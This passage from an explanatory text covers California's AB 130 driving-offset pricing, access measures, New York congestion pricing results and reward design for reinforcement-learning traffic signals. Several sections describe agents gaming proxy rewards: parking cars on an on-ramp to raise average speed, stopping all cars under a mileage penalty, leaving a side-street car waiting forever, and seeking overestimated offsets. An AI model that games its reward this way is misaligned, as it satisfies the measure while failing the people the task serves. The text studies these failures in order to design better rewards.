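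Handy worries instead that the highway can undermine its own mitigation. If a wider freeway is less congested, fewer drivers have a reason to switch to the improved bus service. The buses would do more good without the wider freeway, but the expansion may be the only reason there is money for them. In her view, the only way to fully mitigate the driving from an expansion is not to build it.

California has now made this kind of exchange easier. Assembly Bill 130, which the governor signed in June 2025, created a statewide program that lets a project offset its VMT by paying into a fund for affordable housing. The planning office, now called the Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation, released the final rules for pricing these payments on June 30, 2026.

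The price depends on how much less the residents of an affordable apartment are assumed to drive. Snell & Wilmer's *California Issues Final Guidance for AB 130's Statewide VMT Mitigation Program* (2026), from a law firm, explains the calculation. The state assumes that a market-rate home generates 6.21 car trips a day and an affordable one 4.81, and multiplies each by an average trip length for the region. In the Los Angeles area, the difference comes to 14.5 miles a day. The state then divides the funding each affordable apartment is assumed to need by that reduction, and adds 3% for administration:

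price per daily mile = ($102,300 ÷ 14.5) × 1.03 ≈ $7,267.

A project pays this price once for each daily mile it offsets. Prices vary by region. The FAQ for the Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation's *AB 130 Statewide Vehicle Miles Traveled (VMT) Mitigation Program Guidance* (2026) gives two examples from Milpitas, near San Jose. A highway project that induces a million miles a year would pay $13 million. A 100-unit housing project with 738 daily miles above the threshold would pay about $3.6 million, or $36,000 per home. At the Milpitas price, offsetting the 100 million miles a year in the earlier example of 20 new freeway lane-miles would cost about $1.3 billion.

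#### Full credit for 15% of the cost

The $102,300 is 15% of the average cost of building an affordable apartment in the Los Angeles area. Other funding covers the rest, but the project that pays the 15% can claim the whole estimated reduction in driving. If it could claim only 15% of the reduction, it would pay nearly seven times as much for the same credit.

The state argues that the payment closes the last gap in a building's budget, so the building would not exist without it. Applicants must show that their project is infeasible without the money and, according to the April draft of the guidance, confirm that nobody else is claiming credit for the same reduction. These safeguards are sensible, but it is hard to prove what would have happened without a grant. If one in five of the funded buildings would have found the money elsewhere, a fifth of the credited reduction would have happened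 anyway.

#### What would the site have held instead?

The state assumes that if a developer doesn't build affordable housing on a site, somebody will build market-rate housing there. It credits the program with the difference in driving between the two. Some commenters on the draft wanted to compare the new residents with lower-income households elsewhere in the region, because they thought the program mostly moves such households closer to transit.

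An invented example shows how much this choice matters. A higher-income household would drive 50 miles a day in the suburbs, and a lower-income household would drive 30. Living near a train station would cut either household's driving by 30%. A site near the station has room for one home, and whichever household doesn't get it lives in the suburbs.

| Home near the station | Higher-income household | Lower-income household | Total |
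|---|---|---|---|
| Market-rate | 35 miles | 30 miles | 65 miles |
| Affordable | 50 miles | 21 miles | 71 miles |

The state's method subtracts 21 miles from 35 and credits the affordable home with a reduction of 14. The commenters' method subtracts 21 from 30 and gives a credit of 9. But the two households together drive 6 miles more than they would have if the home had been market-rate. With the same two households in either case, total driving falls only if living near the station reduces the lower-income household's driving by more than it would reduce the higher-income household's.

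The state replies that an analysis of relocation alone would miss much of the effect of new housing, because other people move into the homes that the new residents leave, populations change, and households move between regions. This is a fair criticism of the commenters' method and of the two-household example. But it is also a reason to doubt the state's own number, which leaves out where the residents of the market-rate building would have lived.

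The state's data also don't fully match its assumption. In the April draft, the trip length for market-rate housing is an average over all homes in the region. Residents of a market-rate building beside a train station would probably make shorter trips than average, so the formula may overstate the reduction. The draft also assumed 6.74 daily trips for a market-rate home, a figure that was later revised to 6.21. If trip lengths are equal for both kinds of housing, that revision alone cuts the estimated reduction by about 27%.

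Affordable housing near transit is worth building whether or not it reduces driving. Manville worries that tying it to highways will distort decisions about both. Agencies may put housing money where it does most to make a road look acceptable rather than where people most need homes.

#### Where the program and the law stand in late 2026

Nobody knows yet how widely agencies will use the program. The state is limiting the first phase to publicly funded projects, which can include highways. CEQA Developments' *AB 130's Statewide VMT Mitigation Program* (2026) notes that a developer can use the program only if the local agency reviewing the project has opted in.

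Snell & Wilmer expect the payments to become mandatory in practice once private projects are eligible, because CEQA requires agencies to adopt feasible mitigation. The state disagrees because an agency may prefer another kind of mitigation or find the payment too expensive. A 2026 bill, AB 2552, proposed limits on when an agency could require a developer to pay, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Housing and Community Development (2026).

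The rest of the reform is still in force. In November 2026, voters rejected Proposition 45, which would have set deadlines for environmental reviews and lawsuits for housing, transit and some other projects. With about 76% of votes counted, 55.7% were against it, as Reyes-Velarde (2026) reported in *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape*. Streetsblog California had argued that the measure would also speed up highway expansion.

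### Testing a replacement reward

If the designers of the highway simulation noticed the cars parked on the on-ramp and replaced average speed with a penalty on miles driven, the agent could get a perfect score by stopping every car. This would be equivalent to Manville's boulders, except that no voters or budget committee would restrain the agent.

Designers who replace a reward usually know how the old one failed, so they check whether the new one handles those cases better. VMT does, because it reverses the results for the apartments and the houses. But the new measure can fail in different cases, and the designers have to look for those separately. They can ask what would score best if nobody cared about anything except the new measure. They can also use the test that Tumlin, Dumbaugh and Marshall proposed for LOS, which compares the projects that score well on a measure with the projects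 the public wants. VMT does well on this test for infill housing and badly for the blocked freeway lanes.

A replacement measure can also become less accurate over time. Vehicle miles traveled (VMT) was a good guide to exhaust emissions when nearly all cars burned gasoline. As more drivers switch to electric cars, the same number of miles will produce less exhaust, so VMT will become a weaker guide to emissions even if no agency tries to exploit it. Reward designers therefore need to repeat their tests when conditions change, as well as when they change the reward.

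Offsets need a separate test because agencies calculate them with a formula instead of measuring driving. Suppose two programs each cost $20 for every mile of driving they prevent, but the formula estimates twice the true effect for one of them. That program appears to cost $10 a mile, so an agency trying to save money will choose it and prevent only half the driving it claims. Choosing programs this way favors overestimates even if the formula is right on average. An agent that can cancel a penalty by taking actions with an estimated benefit will have the same incentive to find overestimates.

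AB 130 calls for the University of California to evaluate the program, with a report due to the legislature by July 2031. If the evaluation finds that the credits were too generous, the state can raise the price of new ones, but it cannot easily remove a freeway already built. Designers of a learning agent can usually check an offset formula against measured results before the agent earns any reward from it.

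## Measuring access and charging for harm instead of grading roads

Access, or accessibility, is how easily people can reach the places they want to go. Some planners would rather measure access than grade roads by delay or count vehicle miles traveled (VMT). Others would use several measures together, or charge drivers for the harm they cause and let them decide which trips are worth the price. Each approach corrects a fault of delay or VMT, but each also depends on choices that can become new proxies.

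### Counting the jobs within reach

The simplest measure of access counts the jobs, clinics or shops that somebody can reach within a set time. For jobs,

A = Σ Oⱼ, summed over every place j with tⱼ ≤ T,

where Oⱼ is the number of jobs at place j, tⱼ is the travel time to it, and T is the cutoff.

Suppose traffic averages 12 miles an hour in a dense district and 30 in an outer suburb, and each has three job centers nearby.

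| Drive time | From the dense district | From the suburb |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40,000 jobs, 2 miles away | 5,000 jobs, 5 miles away |
| 25 minutes | 60,000 jobs, 5 miles away | 45,000 jobs, 12.5 miles away |
| 40 minutes | 50,000 jobs, 8 miles away | 150,000 jobs, 20 miles away |

Within 30 minutes, residents of the dense district can reach 100,000 jobs and residents of the suburb can reach 50,000. The dense district has twice the access even though its traffic moves less than half as fast.

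A city that measures access can improve it by speeding up trips or by bringing destinations closer. A new clinic down the street improves access even if traffic stays the same. American transportation policy has historically concentrated on speed, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of Data, Tools, and Metrics for Equity* (2025).

Access also covers people whom other measures miss. Average commute time includes only people with jobs, as the National Academies point out, so it leaves out anyone who is unemployed because no job is within reach. When a New York subway line closed unexpectedly, people in the affected neighborhoods became more likely to be unemployed, especially if they had no car. But other research has found that transit access has no effect on employment among people in poverty, so access is still an imperfect proxy for the outcome that matters.

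### The cutoff and the choice of destinations

Raising the cutoff to 45 minutes reverses the result. Residents of the suburb can now reach 200,000 jobs and residents of the dense district only 150,000.

A fixed cutoff can also favor the wrong projects. Shortening the suburb's 40-minute drive to 31 minutes leaves its 30-minute score at 50,000, but saving one more minute quadruples the score to 200,000. An agency that wants a better score has reason to look for job centers just beyond the cutoff and ignore people whose trips take an hour.

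Planners can remove this sudden jump by giving distant jobs less weight:

A = Σ Oⱼe^(−βtⱼ),

where β controls how quickly a job's value falls with travel time. With β at 0.05 per minute, a job 10 minutes away counts as 0.61 of a job and one 40 minutes away as 0.14. The dense district then scores about 48,000 and the suburb 36,000. With β at 0.02, the suburb wins by 99,000 to 92,000. Planners can estimate β from the trips people make now, but those trips partly reflect the roads and buses they already have.

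The choice of destinations matters just as much. A count of all jobs includes engineering jobs that a nurse cannot do, and it leaves out groceries and doctors. Drive times overstate access for a household without a car. For transit, the National Academies give the example of choosing between counting bus stops within half a mile and counting routes with frequent service. An agency could raise the stop count by adding stops along a route whose bus comes once an hour.

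Designers of a traffic-control agent can likewise bring the reward closer to the outcome they want by basing it on passengers' arrivals instead of car speeds. If the agent earned reward only for trips of under 30 minutes, it would have no reason to help passengers whose trips were bound to take longer. A reward that declines gradually with travel time avoids this problem.

### From a bike lane to better health

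The National Academies recommend choosing measures by mapping the causal chain from an agency's action to the result people want. Money for cycling is an input, and miles of protected bike lane are an output. The share of trips people make by bike is a transportation outcome, which may lead to more exercise and better health.

Agencies like to measure outputs because outputs are easy to count and within their control. But a city can build miles of bike lanes that few people use. The National Academies therefore suggest comparing the output with the outcome, so that an agency can change its plans if the lanes are not getting more people to cycle.

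Planners can also work backward from a bad outcome. Suppose cars often hit pedestrians at an intersection. The immediate cause may be a turning lane that lets drivers take the corner fast. An earlier cause may be a shopping center designed for drivers across the street from a home for older people, and a still earlier one may be zoning that keeps shops away from housing. An agency that measures progress by how many corners it rebuilds will deal only with the immediate cause.

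Measures near the end of the chain are closer to what people want but harder to use. Health depends on diet, income and much else, and it may take decades to change, so a city cannot use it to judge whether last year's bike lane worked. A learning agent has a similar problem when its reward comes long after the action that led to it. Designers may have to train the agent on an earlier measure and use the final outcome to check that the measure still works.

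### Weights and limits

Multimodal level of service gives a street separate grades for driving, transit, walking and cycling. Faster traffic can raise the grade for cars and lower the one for walking, and separate grades make that conflict visible. A city still has to choose between projects, and it may be tempted to combine the grades into one score:

S = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃,

where each g is a grade in points, from 5 for an A to 0 for an F, and each w is the weight of one mode. In this example, buses and walking split whatever weight is left after cars.

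| | Cars | Buses | Walking | Score with cars at 60% | Score with cars at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider road | B | D | E | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Bus lane | D | B | C | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The wider road scores higher if cars have more than half the weight, and the bus lane does if they have less. Even though the city has measured every mode, it can still get the wrong answer by misweighting them. Weighting each mode by its share of the people now on the street leaves out people who would walk there if the street were safer.

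Under a weighted score, a large enough gain in speed can make up for any amount of danger to pedestrians. A hard limit prevents this. If the city requires at least a D for walking, the wider road fails no matter how much weight cars have.

A limit, like the pass marks for delay, gives the city no reason to improve a grade that already passes. A limit that is too strict may also rule out every project.

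In reinforcement learning, designers can set a limit by training an agent to

maximize J(π, R) subject to J(π, C) ≤ d,

where C is a cost, such as the number of collisions, and d is the most the designers will accept. A common training method gives the cost a weight that rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it does not. Designers then have to decide how much harm is acceptable, but not how many minutes of travel time a collision is worth. Because J is an average, an agent can stay within the limit overall and still do great harm on rare occasions.

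### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

Congestion pricing applies an idea that the economist Arthur Pigou published in 1920, that people should pay for the harm their choices do to others. If q cars use a road and each takes a time t(q), the charge for one more car is

toll = v × q × t′(q),

where v is the value of an hour and t′(q) is how much the additional car slows each of the others. At the downtown signal in the apartment example, each additional car adds about 141 seconds to the total wait of the hundred drivers already there. At $20 an hour, the toll would be about 78 cents.

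Drivers who value the trip enough will pay, and others may take the bus or travel later. The city does not have to judge anyone's reasons for traveling.

A toll on an existing road also adds no capacity. Members of Manville's panel disagreed about much else, but everyone present at the end of its last session agreed that California could avoid its dispute over new toll lanes if the law let agencies convert existing lanes to toll lanes.

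### New York's results since January 2025

The economist William Vickrey first proposed road pricing for Manhattan in the 1950s. New York introduced it on January 5, 2025. Most drivers pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak hours and $2.25 overnight. The highways along the two rivers remain free.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs most of the region's transit and collects the toll, published early results in its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026).

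| Measure in 2025 | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering the zone or its free highways | −11% | Estimate based on 2022–2024 traffic |
| Miles driven in the zone | −7.1% | 2024 |
| Speed in the zone and on its free highways, peak toll hours | +4.6% | 2024 |
| Morning speed on bridges and tunnels into the zone | +23% | 2024 |

The figure for the drop in miles driven is uncertain. It averages two estimates from a data company, one of about 3.7% and the other of about 10.5%.

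*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) uses Google Maps data and a comparison with other large American cities to estimate that the toll made speeds in the zone 11% higher than they would have been without it. This is more than twice the MTA's before-and-after figure, perhaps because traffic would otherwise have slowed, though the two figures also come from different data.

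The gain in speed shrank from 15% in the first four months to 10% afterward. Cook and colleagues think some drivers returned once they learned the streets were faster. A new lane can lose its whole benefit this way, but a toll continues to keep some drivers away.

More recent counts show no rebound in entries. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% below the same period of 2025. But the city's measure of yellow-taxi speed fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records. Entries are a poor proxy for congestion because they don't measure how far each vehicle drives inside the zone or how much street space is available.

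Less traffic also did little to reduce air pollution. The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) found no significant effect on pollution in the zone. It also found no increase at monitored sites near highways outside the zone, although levels of one pollutant near the Brooklyn-Queens Expressway fell less than expected. Vehicles produce only about 14% of the city's fine-particle emissions, so a 10% cut in the zone's traffic could not change pollution much. A city that wants cleaner air needs to measure and charge for pollution separately.

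Even a careful estimate of the toll's benefits can be incomplete. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) found in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* that emergency medical crews responded faster after the toll began. They argue that cost-benefit analyses usually omit this gain.

### Effects outside the zone

Cook and colleagues found little evidence that the toll slowed traffic in other neighborhoods, although opponents had expected it to push traffic there. On roads where at least 80% of drivers were also using streets in the zone, speeds rose by 6.4%. Trips that stayed outside the zone became 0.4% to 1.9% faster. Each of these drivers gains very little, but there are so many such trips that drivers who pay no toll receive most of the total benefit.

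However, *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* reports that traffic spilled over onto the East River bridges and streets north of the zone.

Both findings can be right, because some roads can gain cars while the average trip gets faster. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) also compares the zone with other parts of the city, and diverted traffic could distort that comparison. The MTA's counts are mixed. Between spring 2024 and spring 2025, traffic rose 3.2% at one point on the free highway along the East River and fell 7.4% on the Cross Bronx Expressway.

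The choice of comparison can change the apparent effect on business. When *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) compared Manhattan with other parts of New York, visits to Manhattan appeared to fall by about 6.5%, and spending appeared to fall too. Neither change was significant once the analysis accounted for how people move between neighborhoods.

### Who pays and who stops traveling

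A charge sorts trips by how much people will pay, which is itself a proxy for how much the trips matter. A lawyer may hardly notice $9, while a cleaner may give up an important trip to avoid paying it.

Research on London's congestion charge shows why revenue is a poor guide to fairness. SSTI's *Congestion pricing impacts people differently depending on their income* (2023) describes a study in which the top 40% of earners paid 60% of the revenue. But low-income travelers were more likely to drop trips, while high earners more often switched to another way of traveling. People who drop a trip pay no charge, so revenue doesn't measure their loss.

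A city can use the money from the charge to compensate people it leaves worse off. In some economic models, the right refunds leave every income group better off. Ren, Ji and Chow (2025), in *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing*, examine how better transit could make up for losses in New York. The state has committed the revenue to transit, which helps low-income people who ride it but does less for those who have to drive.

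### Choosing the price

The MTA's board approved a peak toll of $15, but the state paused the program in June 2024 and revived it that November at $9, so politics strongly influenced the price. State law also requires the toll to raise enough to fund $15 billion of transit projects. That goal can conflict with reducing traffic, because a toll high enough to keep nearly everyone out would raise very little.

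Revenue forecasts can be wrong too. In Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*, the creator of a traffic model that officials used to write the 2019 law says he expected at least $60 million a month after expenses. The actual amount has been at most about $50 million.

A single entry charge also cannot fully reflect differences in congestion and pollution between trips, and it leaves nearby roads unpriced, as *For Whom the Bridge Tolls* notes. In New York, a driver who parks two blocks inside the zone pays the same $9 as one who circles for hours. Taxis and app-based cars can instead collect 75 cents or $1.50 from passengers on each trip, so they can cruise empty without paying. Their share of weekday entries rose from about 27.5% in fall 2023 to 33.8% in 2025, although the earlier counts may have missed some of them.

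Reward designers can apply the same principle by subtracting a price for each unit of harm:

reward = benefit − p × harm.

Designers should penalize the harm itself wherever they can measure it. An agent penalized for each car it sends into a zone might hold cars at the boundary and block the streets there. A penalty for each minute of delay to anyone, inside or outside the zone, would remove that incentive.

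Tolls have an advantage over reward penalties because travelers know what their own trips are worth, while an agent has only the benefits its designers wrote into the reward. If the designers overstate a benefit or set p too low, the agent will accept the penalty and keep causing the harm.

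## Reward choices in learned traffic control and their results

Researchers have been training reinforcement learning agents to run traffic signals since about 2000, mostly in simulation. They have rewarded short queues, high speeds, low emissions and many other outcomes. Several of these rewards produce agents that keep drivers waiting much less than conventional signals do, but the best reward at one English junction was the worst across a network in Germany. Few of the rewards include pedestrians or bus passengers.

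### How an agent runs a signal

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) simulates a real four-way junction in Greater Manchester. The agent receives only what the sensors there could provide, which is a record of which stretches of lane had cars on them and which lights were green over the past 12 seconds. It then chooses whether to give the main road or the side roads a green light. If it picks the light that is already green, that light stays green for another 0.6 seconds. If it picks the other, an ordinary signal controller makes the change and enforces minimum green times and safety gaps.

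A neural network estimates the return from each choice, and the agent normally takes the choice with the higher estimate. During training it sometimes picks at random, so that it also learns about choices it would otherwise never make. At larger junctions the agent chooses among more phases, which are sets of green lights that do not conflict. The Manchester junction also has a pedestrian phase, but the researchers left it out.

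After each choice the agent receives its reward. These are the usual ones:

| Reward | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | −Σ qᵢ | qᵢ is the number of cars queuing in lane i |
| Waiting time | −Σ wᵥ | wᵥ is how long car v has waited so far |
| Delay | −Σ Δt(1 − sᵥ/L) | sᵥ is the car's speed, L the speed limit and Δt the time step |
| Average speed | (1/n) Σ sᵥ/L | n is the number of cars near the junction |
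| Throughput | N | N is the number of cars that crossed since the last choice |
| Pressure | −(P₁ − P₂) | P₁ is the density of traffic coming in, P₂ the density on the roads leading out |
| Emissions | −Σ eᵥ | eᵥ is the car's CO2 output |

Some researchers count only the waiting since the agent's last choice, which makes a waiting-time reward behave much like queue length.

### Training on one quantity and reporting another

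Drivers care about how long their trips take, but nobody knows that until the trip ends. If an agent makes a choice every five seconds, an eight-minute trip spans 96 choices at every signal in the network. It's hard to tell from a reward at the end which of those choices helped. Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023) point out in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control* that travel time also depends on speed limits and existing congestion, which the agent doesn't control.

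Designers train the agent on something they can measure at every step, such as queue length, and report the results as average waiting time or travel time. The choice of reward also depends on the available equipment. Wire loops under the road are enough to estimate a queue, but measuring each car's wait takes sensors that can recognize individual vehicles.

Reporting a different quantity from the training reward is good practice, because a policy that merely exploits the reward will probably do badly on the reported measure. This doesn't help detect problems that neither quantity measures.

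### One junction in Manchester

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues trained ten agents on each reward and kept the best one. They tested it in 100 simulated scenarios at each of three traffic levels, the highest slightly more than the junction could handle. The table shows the average wait per car, in seconds, for some of the rewards and for two conventional controllers.

| Reward or controller | 1,714 cars an hour | 2,117 cars an hour | 2,400 cars an hour |
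|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, adjusted for demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Delay | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Stopped time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Longest queue first (no learning) | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |
| Vehicle-actuated signal (no learning) | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

Most of the learned controllers did well. In the heaviest traffic, the best one cut waiting time by almost half compared with a vehicle-actuated signal, a type common in Britain that extends the green light while cars keep arriving. In light traffic, however, serving the longest queue worked about as well as any of the learned controllers.

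The researchers judged every agent by stopped time, but rewarding stopped time directly gave poor results in heavy traffic. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, stopped time adds up events since the last choice, while speed describes only the present, which suits the learning method better. Second, stopped time ignores cars crawling forward in a jam. The second reason fits the results better, because the delay reward also adds up past events but counts crawling cars, and it did well.

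The scale of the reward may also matter. Dividing stopped time by an estimate of demand reduced the average wait in heavy traffic from 26.3 to 17.7 seconds. When demand is fixed, this only divides the reward by a constant, which doesn't change which policy is best, so the improvement probably came from easier learning.

Small differences in the table mean little, because waits in heavy traffic varied by several seconds between scenarios. Keeping only the best of ten agents also hides how often training with a given reward produces a bad one. But throughput's failure as a reward is too large to be noise, and it occurred at every traffic level.

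### A side street that never gets a green

A simple example shows how a reasonable reward can fail one group of drivers completely. Every 15 seconds, an agent chooses which road gets a green light. Six cars arrive on the main road in each interval, and up to 15 can cross during a green. One car is waiting on the side street, and no others arrive there. Giving it a green stops six main-road cars for one interval, and they cross in the next one along with six new arrivals. The example ignores the time lost when the lights change and uses a discount factor of 0.8.

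| Reward | Return if the side street gets a green now | Return if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 1 + 0.8 × 12 + 0.64 × 6 + … = 29.8 | 6 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.64 × 6 + … = 30 |
| Queue length | −6 | −(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = −5 |
| Waiting time, in seconds | −45 | −(15 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.64 × 45 + …) = −375 |

With a throughput or queue reward, the agent does better by leaving the side-street car where it is. Fifteen seconds later, one car is still waiting and six more are arriving, so the same choice is best again and the car never moves. The waiting-time reward counts the whole wait so far, so the penalty grows until serving the side street is worthwhile. Here it is worthwhile at once, because the six stopped cars wait only 7.5 seconds each on average.

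Raising the discount factor to 0.9 would make all three agents serve the side street. A busier main road could bring the problem back for the throughput and queue rewards.

The average wait would hide the problem. If 1,440 cars cross on the main road without stopping in an hour and one car waits all 3,600 seconds, the average is 2.5 seconds per car, which earns an A for level of service. Koohy, Stein and colleagues, in *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, found that the simulator SUMO omits from its output cars that have not reached their destination when the simulation ends, so a controller that strands drivers can look better than one that gets them through slowly. Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Cruising*, correct a related error in highway simulations by counting cars still waiting to enter as having a speed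 of zero.

A waiting-time reward also differs from total waiting. If the penalty counts each car's wait so far every 15 seconds, one car that waits a minute adds 15 + 30 + 45 + 60 = 150, while four cars that wait 15 seconds each add only 60. The penalty is therefore lower when the same total wait is spread among more drivers. Many people would call that fair, but the designer makes this choice about fairness by picking the formula.

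### Several junctions in Ingolstadt

When every junction has its own agent, each agent's choices determine when cars reach the next junction. As the agents learn, they keep changing the traffic at neighboring junctions, so a policy that once worked may stop working. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

Koohy and colleagues tested 11 rewards on a simulated road network in Ingolstadt, Germany, with traffic based on real demand. They trained the agents 20 times on each reward and compared them with MOVA, a commercial system that British cities have used since the 1980s. They also repeated the test with 1.5 times the traffic. These are some of the average waits per car, in seconds:

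| Reward or controller | Normal traffic | 1.5 times the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 34 | 186 |
| Longest wait × queue length | 41 | 118 |
| Longest wait | 45 | 182 |
| Longest wait, including neighbors' | 50 | 337 |
| Queue length | 67 | 320 |
| MOVA (no learning) | 163 | 220 |
| Pressure | 275 | 652 |
| Average speed | 1,282 | 1,380 |

Seven of the 11 rewards beat MOVA in normal traffic, some by a wide margin. In heavier traffic, only four did, and all four included waiting time. Koohy and colleagues think agents trained on queues alone kept favoring the busiest direction and left cross traffic waiting, as in the side-street example.

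Rewarding average speed gave the best results in Manchester and the worst in Ingolstadt. Koohy and colleagues suspect that an agent could not tell whether it or a signal upstream had caused low speeds. The formula may also have contributed, because the penalty stops growing once every car at a junction has stopped. The average speed is then zero whether there are five cars or fifty. The two studies also differ in method, since the Manchester figures come from the best of ten agents and the Ingolstadt figures average all 20 runs.

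Researchers developed pressure mainly on grids and long main roads, and Koohy and colleagues suggest that it struggles with Ingolstadt's less regular layout, even though it takes account of the roads leading out of a junction. Adding neighbors' waits to the reward did not help either. In heavy traffic, agents that considered only their own junction's longest wait did much better.

Other attempts to consider traffic beyond one junction have worked. US DOT's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) describes agents on Sheppard Avenue that took account of congestion farther upstream. In simulation, they reduced the total time vehicles spent in the network by up to 19% compared with the city's own signal plan.

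A city might still prefer a system with a worse average if it is more predictable. In the heavier Ingolstadt traffic, the middle half of MOVA's runs had average waits between 214 and 228 seconds. For the waiting-time reward, the same range was 74 to 270 seconds, so at least a quarter of the controllers trained with it did worse than MOVA. A reward that multiplied the longest wait by the queue length gave a low average and a narrower range, 73 to 108 seconds.

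### Rewarding low emissions directly

Schumacher and colleagues at the University of Potsdam compared rewards for traffic control at a simulated crossing of two roads. An agent trained on average speed ended up with clearly lower emissions than one trained on emissions directly, the obvious reward for a city that wants less CO2. The agent trained on emissions improved in its first simulated hour and then stopped improving.

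They also measured the rank correlation between each reward and emissions over training. A value of −1 means that a higher reward always went with lower emissions.

| Reward | Correlation with CO2 |
|---|---|
| CO2 itself | −1.00 |
| Queue length and braking combined | −0.89 |
| Average speed | −0.83 |
| Queue length | −0.36 |
| Braking | +0.51 |

The CO2 reward correlated perfectly with the goal by definition, but the agent still learned little from it. Schumacher and colleagues conclude that a reward needs both expressiveness, meaning that it correlates with the goal, and informativeness, meaning that the agent can learn a good policy from it.

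The agent rewarded for reducing braking did reduce it, but emissions went up, probably because a car held at a red light isn't braking, but its engine is still running. A reward that weighted braking and queue length equally produced the lowest emissions of all. Combining queue length with speed worked only when queue length had almost no weight. Schumacher and colleagues could not predict which combinations would succeed from how well each measure performed on its own.

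This is good evidence that the true objective can be a poor training signal, but it doesn't show that CO2 always is. The agents trained for only about 30 simulated hours with one learning method, and more training or different settings might have made the CO2 reward work. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Freeway Traffic Control Concerning Emissions* (Goncu, Silgu and Celikoglu, 2026) describes an emissions reward that didn't have this problem. Its agents controlled speed limits and ramp signals on a simulated freeway. One was penalized directly for emissions, and another for a mix of fuel use and variation in speed and acceleration. Fuel consumption under the two agents never differed by more than 1%.

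The freeway agents also earned reward for moving traffic, which may have guided their learning where an emissions reward alone would not. A direct emissions reward is also harder to use on a real road. A simulator can output each car's exhaust at any moment, but a road agency usually has to infer it from speed and acceleration. A proxy that performs within 1% of the direct measure is therefore the better choice for a real road.

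### From one junction to 164

A reward or learning method that performs best at one intersection may not perform best at another. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 conference paper, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues tested this on 164 intersections modeled on Salt Lake City. They compared four learning methods with two conventional ones, a carefully tuned fixed timetable and a rule called max pressure, which gives the green to the direction with the greatest pressure. They trained a new agent for each intersection, so no agent was tested on an intersection it hadn't trained on.

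Each method's score was its average delay relative to an untuned timetable, with more weight given to common types of intersection. At the single Ingolstadt junction that earlier researchers had used, a learning method called IPPO scored 0.84, or 16% less delay than the timetable. Across the 164 intersections, it scored about 1.7, or about 70% more delay. IPPO was the worst of the six methods, and both conventional methods beat all four learning methods.

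Jayawardana and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that reinforcement learning is wrong for traffic signals. Their point is about testing, since researchers may tune a method's settings, including its reward weights, until it works at one junction, and those settings can work badly elsewhere. The same thing happened in simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

Training agents for hundreds of intersections takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried estimating overall performance from a sample. They grouped similar intersections, tested one from each group, and weighted each result by the size of its group. This gave reasonably accurate estimates with half as many tests.

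Recent results from single junctions are encouraging but need the same check. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compares an agent with a well-tuned vehicle-actuated signal, a stronger baseline than a fixed timetable. The agent could use all eight phases of a standard American signal and reduced average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the direction of travel. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), an agent reduced delay in medium traffic by 46% compared with a fixed timetable and by 34% compared with an actuated signal.

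### Cars that count the delay they cause

Agents' rewards also interact when the agents are cars choosing routes. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 human drivers who choose between a short route and a slightly longer one. Cars on the short route have to yield where the routes meet. Everyone is best off if all 22 take the short route, and the drivers learn to do so. Ten of them then switch to automated cars, which have to learn their routes from scratch.

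When each automated car earned reward only for its own short trip, the cars failed to settle on the best route. Their trips averaged 62 to 66 seconds, and the human drivers' trips 62 to 70. The researchers then added a penalty for the delay each car caused to others:

reward = −tⱼ − β Σ tanh(tᵢ − tᵢ′).

Here tⱼ is the car's own travel time, tᵢ is another driver's travel time, and tᵢ′ is what that driver's time would have been if car j had not been on the road. The weight β sets how much other drivers' delay counts in the reward. With this reward, travel times fell to between 57 and 60 seconds for automated cars and to about 51 or 52 seconds for human drivers.

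This penalty resembles the congestion toll described earlier, but it solved a different problem. The selfish reward was correctly specified, since the best outcome for each car was also the best for everyone. But the cars could not find that outcome while all learning at once, and the extra penalty made it easier to find.

The tanh function keeps extreme values from disrupting training by compressing each driver's delay into a range from −1 to 1, so delaying a driver by 20 seconds counts hardly more than delaying them by two. A car that delays one driver by 40 seconds gets a much smaller penalty than a car that delays 20 drivers by two seconds each, although the total delay is the same.

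On a model of the real road network of Saint-Arnoult in France, with 111 travelers and ten automated cars, the benefit almost disappeared. Including delay to all drivers in the reward reduced total travel time from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, or about 0.02%, which is less than the variation between runs. The combined travel time of the ten automated cars fell by about 0.4%, and six of them had shorter trips. Training was brief and the cars were a small share of traffic, so the method might do better in other conditions. It also takes a lot of computation, because researchers have to rerun the simulation without each car to measure the delay it caused.

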